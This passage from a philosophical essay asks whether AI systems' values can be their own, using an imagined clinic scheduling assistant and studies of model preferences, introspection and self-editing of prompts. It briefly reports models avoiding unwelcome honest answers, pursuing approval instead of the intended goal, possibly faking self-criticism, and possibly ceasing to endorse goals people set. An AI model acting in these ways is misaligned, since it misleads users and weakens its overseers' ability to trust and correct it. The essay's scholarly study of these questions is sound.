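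The distinction is useful because the clinic's assistant clearly has the first ability but not the second. The worry that holding a machine responsible would excuse its developers is weaker. List holds that responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will, and even a responsible machine would not excuse its developers, because both can be fully responsible for the same result. The case for requiring emotions relies partly on surveys in which people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. Those surveys measure ordinary opinion, which could be wrong.

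### Reflection that can change a goal

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), which asks whether AI systems could soon matter morally for their own sake, distinguishes three levels of agency. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do about it. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A rational agent can also ask whether these attitudes are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct. Citing Frankfurt, the paper says that desires become "ours" in a new sense when we endorse them through reflection.

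The clinic's assistant is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and desires at all. It can drop a lesser aim, such as phoning every patient twice, when that aim doesn't serve U. But it can't reject U, so at most it is reflective about its means.

In this scheme, rational agency includes reflective agency. Watson would probably object, since he thought people usually judge actions before they judge desires. Like the five-year-old who pushed her brother off the swing, a machine might learn to assess reasons for acting before it could endorse or reject a desire.

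For personhood, Ward requires agency, the ability to attribute mental states to others, and self-awareness, which he divides into four abilities. An AI assistant with the first knows facts about programs of its type. With the second, it also knows that these facts apply to *it*, as the philosopher John Perry realised that he was the shopper leaving a trail of sugar. With the third, it can learn about its own states by introspection, without relying on its training data. The fourth is the ability to evaluate oneself and one's goals and, in a phrase Ward takes from Dennett, to "induce oneself to change".

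The assistant could have the first three abilities and use them all to fill the appointment book. It lacks the fourth, so Ward does not consider it a person. He points out that a theory of self-reflection would have to go beyond the standard model of a rational agent, which optimises a fixed utility function. He also thinks a system that could reflect on its values would be harder to control. Coercion might give it a specific reason to stop endorsing the goals people gave it.

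A change of goals isn't enough to make a machine's preferences its own, since a memory fault could also change its goals. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) distinguishes between a system that revises a belief because it has turned out to be mistaken and one that merely changes state in response to new input. We need the same distinction for preferences. Suppose one receptionist tells an assistant that urgent patients matter most and it starts to favour them, and then another tells it the opposite and it switches back. Its priorities have changed twice, but it has not corrected a mistake either time.

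Rousse also requires a subject to preserve its commitments over time, notice conflicts between them and explain them to others when asked. This bears on whether a system could reflect in the relevant sense just by reasoning within a conversation or would have to keep learning afterwards, a question Ward leaves open. If an assistant decides that urgent patients matter more but retains no trace of the decision an hour later, it has hardly acquired a policy of the kind Bratman described.

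### A test for commitment

One difficulty with all these conditions is that nobody can reliably identify a machine's beliefs and desires by examining its internal workings. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, therefore looks for a behavioural test of whether a system is committed to a norm. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a system needs this commitment before anyone can hold it accountable for breaking the norm.

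Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein argues that a commitment is more than a disposition to do something, or a disposition to acquire such a disposition. A man might be prone to getting hooked on social media without thinking he ought to scroll all day. Adding still higher-order dispositions would not produce a commitment either. A committed person is ready to criticise himself when he fails and to try to do better.

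Fleig-Goldstein proposes a sign of commitment called meta-reflection. Every system works under constraints, such as limited time, memory or information. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy available under those constraints would achieve the goal better. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it keeps using resource-rational strategies when someone changes its constraints. The capacity is unbounded if this holds for every change, and bounded if it holds only for some.

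A tester could examine the clinic's assistant like this:

1. Choose an environment and a goal whose achievement anyone can measure, such as the number of kept appointments.
2. Find out what limits the assistant's performance.
3. Add or remove a limit. The tester might cut off its text messages or give it more computing time.
4. See whether it does as well as anything could under the new limits.

The assistant passes the test for that constraint if it starts phoning the patients most likely to forget, and fails if it keeps trying to send texts. The change has to affect how hard the task is, so repainting the waiting room would not work as a test.

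The test also allows some comparisons. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sets of constraints under which two agents fail. The first agent has the stronger commitment if

$$
B_1 \subsetneq B_2
$$

which means that everything that defeats the first also defeats the second, and something else defeats the second too. A vegan who would eat meat only to avoid starving is more committed than one who would also eat it to be polite. But if one gives in only to hunger and the other only to politeness, the test does not rank them.

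Fleig-Goldstein can also distinguish between two vegans who would both eat meat on a desert island. One thinks doing so would be wrong, and the other thinks veganism allows exceptions for survival. If both became better at resisting hunger, the first might refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it because she wasn't failing at anything she had set out to do.

The assistant could do very well on this test. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such results, saying that a smart toaster that orders its own bread when the bread box is empty has a weak commitment to making toast. But responsibility requires strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. The assistant would therefore not be accountable for treating patients unfairly, however well it fills the book, because it has no commitment to fairness.

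The compulsive hand-washer is a harder case for this test. If the water is off at home, she goes next door, and if her neighbour is out, she buys bottled water. By this test she is committed to washing, although she hates it. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that she is also committed to stopping, since she would leave the tap alone if a drug eased her compulsion. That seems right, but then she has two commitments, and the test doesn't show which of them is her own. Despite its name, meta-reflection does not require a system to reflect on whether its goal is worth pursuing.

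### Sampling and choosing

Many AI systems now work by generating text. A language model gives each possible next token, which is roughly a word, a score $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}
$$

The program then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across the options. Suppose a clinic asks such a model who should get the last appointment of the day, and the probabilities are 0.7 for a feverish child and 0.3 for a man with a sore knee. If the clinic asked ten times, the model would pick the child about seven times.

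Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model that produces an answer by sampling has not chosen it, because randomness makes the result uncertain without making anyone its author. This is surely correct, and we would say the same of the hand-washer if she sometimes walked past the sink by chance.

But it doesn't follow that the system makes no choices. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet would still deny that the model chooses. His case therefore also depends on the claim that responsibility requires commitments. He argues that commitments require states that mean something *to the system itself* and an ability to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty rather than mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks language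 models are in the same position, even when they generate several lines of reasoning and select one.

List would say that a description of tokens and probabilities can be accurate without being the only accurate description. Nobody finds a choice by looking at single neurons either. Keshet replies that a system doesn't really have beliefs just because it is useful to treat it as if it did. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of Dennett's view, but Keshet offers no test for when a machine's states mean something to it. His account of training also focuses on predicting the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that developers usually add a second stage, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's responses and the developers push the model towards the better ones. This stage may not give the model commitments, but an argument based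 on prediction alone doesn't rule them out.

### Six verdicts on the assistant

| Account | What a system needs | Verdict on the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| List | Intentional agency, alternatives and causal control | It has free will only if we need to cite its beliefs and goals to explain it well |
| *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* | The ability to revise ultimate goals, with consciousness and emotions | It has functional autonomy but not free will |
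| Long and colleagues | For reflective agency, the ability to accept or reject its own attitudes | It may be an intentional agent, but it can't reflect on U |
| Ward | Agency, understanding of other minds, and self-awareness that includes self-reflection | It is not a person |
| Fleig-Goldstein | Strong enough commitment to the relevant norms | It may be committed to filling the book, but it isn't accountable for unfairness |
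| Keshet | States that mean something to the system, and actions it regards as its own | It is not responsible for anything |

List and Fleig-Goldstein give the assistant the most credit, and neither asks whether it could find fault with U.

### Does the assistant prefer anything?

The assistant's preferences can be its own only if it has preferences. Frankfurt's broad sense of "desire" doesn't require feeling, so he might have agreed that the assistant desires to fill the book. Its ranking is at least stable and guides everything the assistant does. But Long and colleagues point out that some philosophers think desires require conscious feeling. On that view, the assistant only behaves as if it preferred full days to empty ones.

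Language models raise a different doubt, about whether they have preferences at all, because nobody has written down a ranking for them. Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of the internal states but think the evidence of the dispositions is inconclusive. A model can have one without the other. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model had learned to continue games with legal moves, so this result gives no reason to think it wanted to win.

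A language model might even be the reverse of Frankfurt's wanton, and produce fluent opinions about desires that it doesn't have.

### Values that come from training

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also argues, following Kane, that a goal a developer wrote can't be the system's own, because the system is not its ultimate source. But by that standard, the salesman's dislike of being despised was not his own either, and most other human values would not belong to the people who hold them.

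The objection also fits the clinic's assistant better than it fits trained systems. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward, but Ward notes that the resulting system may not adopt the reward as its goal. Developers who reward politeness might end up with a system that pursues approval, a goal nobody chose. But the goal doesn't become the system's own because nobody chose it, just as a murderous desire wouldn't become Natalie's own because a freak storm caused it.

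Fleig-Goldstein thinks that values learned through training can be real commitments. A dog may learn through reward and punishment not to take food from the table. If it still obeys when it is hungry and its owner has left the room, it has some commitment to the rule, though probably too little for anyone to blame it for breaking the rule. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar claim about GPT-4, an older language model that, unlike GPT-3, did not give in when a user insisted that three plus three is seven.

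Mele's condition about bypassed capacities better distinguishes between kinds of training. Before its first training, a system has no more capacity to assess values than Ernie's zygote had, so that training bypasses no such capacity. But if developers retrained a system overnight to care about something else after it had become able to assess its values, its position would be much closer to Beth's. Parents who want to teach a child honesty have to work partly through what she already cares about, and she can argue with them, whereas retraining can alter the standards a system would use to object.

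Suppose the clinic replaces its assistant with one that learned from staff ratings. Staff gave higher ratings when nobody complained, so the assistant tends to give earlier slots to patients who complain loudly. After some months it notices that quieter patients with worse symptoms are waiting longer. This conflicts with the weight it gives to medical need everywhere else, so it stops counting complaints as a reason. It keeps to this when a patient shouts at the receptionist, and can explain why if the manager asks. Its concern for medical need also came from training, but it can still use that concern to correct how it treats complaints. The salesman likewise used his wish for his children to trust him to criticise his lying, and that wish had causes too.

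This assistant has done something the assistant with U could never do, and if it has preferences at all, there is a good case for calling the new priority its own. The case would be weaker if its developers had trained it to produce convincing stories about changing its mind. To rule that out, the manager would have to check whether the conflict the assistant describes actually changed its behaviour.

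## Do today's language models evaluate the values they act on?

The clinic's second assistant favoured patients who complained, noticed that it did, judged this wrong and stopped. Researchers could test a real language model for any of four similar things:

- stable preferences
- accurate knowledge of its own dispositions
- an evaluation of those dispositions
- a change in conduct because of that evaluation

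Only the evaluation and the resulting change bear directly on the claim that free agents evaluate their values, since a wanton could have stable preferences and full knowledge of them. But a model without stable preferences would have nothing to evaluate, and one that was wrong about its dispositions would evaluate dispositions it doesn't have. Researchers have also studied preferences far more than evaluation.

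### Do the preferences fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of statements about possible outcomes. They reported that the choices were stable and transitive (if a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C). Larger models' choices seemed more coherent.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the earlier study and made seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. A statement about free speech, for example, might range from a right to criticise the government in private to a right to do so anywhere. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

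Across 16 set-ups, models passed this test 59.5 per cent of the time on average. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed 80.1 per cent of the time when it could write out its reasoning first. When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, but their choices elsewhere were not consistent with that judgment.

The test is strict, because one stray answer in twenty can be enough to fail it. Curves with no reversals still fitted the results closely, so the models probably have real leanings. Written reasoning helped some models, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7. The gains tended to be smallest on subjects where preferences were least coherent, such as religion. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings out existing order rather than creating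 it.

A model might also have several coherent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports patterns of choice that no single ranking can explain, and finds that a mixture of rankings often predicts new choices better. A company would look similarly inconsistent if three directors with different priorities took turns answering its letters. If models are like this, it is unclear which ranking a model would be evaluating, or which it would use as the standard.

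Models' preferences also vary with how researchers ask about them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested small models from five families on everyday dilemmas. The values behind the models' short verdicts correlated only weakly with the values they put first in longer answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Individual answers varied with the wording, but each model's answers clustered around a stable centre. The paper concludes that models have values of their own, though the stable centre could also be a habit of answering surveys in a certain way.

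Experiments are more informative when models have to carry out their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, a trend that Ajayi and colleagues did not find in choices between statements. A model that values honesty has reason to criticise its own habit of avoiding awkward questions, but the experiment did not test whether any model would.

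### What will a model give up?

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did when acting on those preferences meant giving something up. Each model explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on subjects the model had said it would most like to discuss, such as consciousness. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism of the model.

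Each of the three models had ten sessions under each of three sets of rules, for a total of 90. Under one set, entry was free. Under the second, the favourite room cost 20 coins and the critical room cost 2. Under the third, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the critical room paid 20. The table shows the average number of letters that two of the models read.

| | Opus 4: favourite subjects | Opus 4: criticism | Sonnet 4: favourite subjects | Sonnet 4: criticism |
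|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Favourite room costs most | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Critical room pays most | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read more about its favourite subjects whatever the price, but only slightly more when the room with criticism paid more. Sonnet 4 switched to the room with criticism when that room paid. Sonnet 3.7 had almost no preference when entry was free, and it also chose the rooms that paid coins.

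The costs may not have meant much, because the models weren't told what the coins were for and each started with 200 when rooms charged for entry. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left. So although the results support a stable preference in Opus 4, they are weaker evidence than a person's decision to give up something she needs.

A model's preferences may also fail to motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used seven models' choices to rank outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted further choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low for that model.

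Language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models being tested to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so those models could have done better work.

Watson might doubt that these rankings amount to values, since they did not move the models to work harder. But the rankings may guide what a model chooses without affecting how well it works. A conscientious translator, for example, would do her best whichever charity her client supported, and we would not conclude that she had no values. Even so, we can't infer from a coherent set of choices what moves a model in other situations.

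### Do models know their own dispositions?

A model can describe itself accurately because its training data included the description. Lindsey (2026) tried to rule this out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the internal states of Claude models and checking whether their reports changed too. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a word, such as "dust", then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

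With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the standard models claimed to detect anything. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injections produced answers that suggested introspection.

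In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer seems to have depended on its earlier internal states, but because Lindsey had altered them, it claimed a word he had chosen. People who defend a photograph they did not pick make a similar mistake, though probably for different reasons.

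Lindsey warns that this ability is unreliable and that models may invent the details they add, such as how an injected thought feels. The latest model he tested was Opus 4.1, so newer models may do better. Noticing "dust" is also very different from knowing what one values. An experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Ward cites, comes closer to showing that kind of knowledge. They trained models to make risky decisions, using data that never mentioned risk-taking, and the models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. But a model can know it has this disposition without having any view on whether taking risks is a good idea.

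### Does reasoning about values change the answer?

If models evaluate their values, we might expect their advice to fit those values better when they think first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this on 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. For each situation, a model rated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten values, such as security and achievement. It then gave advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Other models judged which values the advice supported.

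The table compares four models on the same 500 situations. A score of 1 means the advice matched the stated values perfectly, and random labels would score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that a model's answer does not follow from its seemingly principled reasoning. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

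That description may be too harsh. A woman advising her son on whether to take a better-paid job may consider achievement and decide that his health matters more here. Her advice would then match her initial ratings less well because she had deliberated. The differences are also small, and the judging models agreed only moderately with human raters. But the results do undermine the assumption that a model follows its stated values more faithfully when it reasons about them.

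One of the sessions with the four rooms is more suggestive. The critical room paid the most coins, and Opus 4 wrote, "I need to resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins by revisiting rooms." It then stayed in the hallway until the end, except for one brief visit to a room, where it read nothing. This looks like an evaluation followed by a change in conduct. But in the next session, the same model went in and out of the critical room to collect coins and described this as a meaningful service. Sonnet 4 sometimes said it would try another room and then kept reading where it was.

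Even the hallway session has a simpler explanation. A language model continues the text it is given, and in a story, someone who has just confessed to greed usually tries to behave better. Opus 4 may have stopped collecting coins because it found fault with doing so, or because stopping was the natural next event in the diary it was writing. We can't tell which from the log of a single session.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

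Ward wrote in January 2025 that he knew of no work evaluating whether AI systems can reflect on their goals and change themselves as a result. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, had already claimed that models do something similar. She gave models moral dilemmas, added complications such as personal relationships, and prompted the models to reconsider. She took their revised judgments as signs of compatibilist free will. But models also change their answers when a question is merely reworded, so a revised judgment is poor evidence that a model has evaluated its values.

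Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models change their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, try it out in test conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs the models had no goal, in others the task was to become happier, and in others to become better in whatever sense they chose.

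Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run. Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds, on the grounds that further changes without evidence of a problem would be dishonest. GPT-4o did so in 11 per cent of its runs, and one run, which Stroganov extended, reached 101 rounds. All six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts.

Opus 4.5 gave a good reason for stopping, like the bookkeeper who trusted her total. But a model might also stop early because its training favours short tasks, as a person might stop reflecting because she is tired.

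Researchers have begun to test what Ward found untested, so his statement now needs qualification. But a model that adds "be honest" to an empty page has not found fault with anything it was doing before. Stroganov's evidence that values persisted also comes from the wording of the prompts, not from the models' conduct. The study is therefore better evidence of which values models profess than of whether they would reject a value they had been acting on.

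### Models trained to approve

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including diaries, confessions and philosophy, so they can produce convincing self-criticism whether or not they have evaluated anything. This is a problem for every test that relies on what a model writes about itself.

Developers also train models towards particular values. One method, constitutional AI, uses feedback from an AI system that assesses a model's answers against written principles. Anthropic has published a constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. We would expect successful training to make Claude endorse honesty, so the endorsement alone can't show that Claude has examined honesty and found it worth having.

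A model's denial that it has feelings is no more informative than a claim to have them. Tagliabue and Dung also wanted to give models a questionnaire about well-being, but most commercial models they tried refused up to 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They blame the refusals on training that discourages models from saying they have feelings. They point out that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none, and that a model's claim to be suffering is not evidence either if it was trained to say so.

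None of this shows that models can't evaluate their values, and whether values from training could be a system's own is a separate question. People also learn from others how to talk about their motives. The five-year-old who pushed her brother off the swing may at first say "I shouldn't have done that" only because her father expects it, but we start to believe her when she waits for her turn the next day with nobody watching.

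### A proposed experiment

To tell evaluation apart from learned talk, researchers need a case where the two should lead to different conduct. The design proposed below again uses a clinic's appointment book.

1. Make two groups of copies of one model. By rewarding choices alone, train one group to give appointments to the sickest patients and the other to give them to whoever booked first. The training should include no discussion of either policy.
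2. Train both groups, again through choices alone, to go by booking order when patients book online. This habit conflicts with how the sickest-first group behaves elsewhere but fits how the other group behaves.
3. Show each copy a plain record of its own decisions, ask whether it would change anything, and let it save one standing instruction for itself.
4. Start a new conversation that contains only this instruction, and give the copy new online bookings to sort, with the requests worded in many different ways.

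| | Sickest-first group | Booking-order group |
|---|---|---|
| The copies judge by the values they act on | They criticise the online habit and drop it | They see nothing wrong with the habit and keep it |
| The copies repeat what they learned to say | They probably criticise the habit | They probably criticise it too |

Both groups would have learned from the same human writing, most of which presumably favours treating the sickest patients first. If only the sickest-first group rejected the habit, repeating what they had read could not easily explain the difference. If both groups rejected it, the result would be ambiguous, because the booking-order group might still have a general concern for sick people from its earlier training.

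A copy might also change its behavior only because models tend to follow instructions. To check this, the researchers could secretly swap some of the saved instructions between the groups. A copy that followed the other group's instruction as readily as its own would be like the assistant that changed its priorities whenever a different receptionist spoke to it. Other copies could see their records but, before sorting the new bookings, write about the clinic's opening hours instead of an evaluation. If their behavior changed just as much as that of the copies that wrote evaluations, the evaluation would not have caused the change.

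In a more demanding version, the researchers would leave the copies' records among the clinic's other files and give the copies ordinary work, without asking them to judge the records. If copies in the sickest-first group raised the problem themselves and then sorted online bookings differently, while the other group did neither, the first group's self-criticism would be much harder to explain as something they produce whenever asked.
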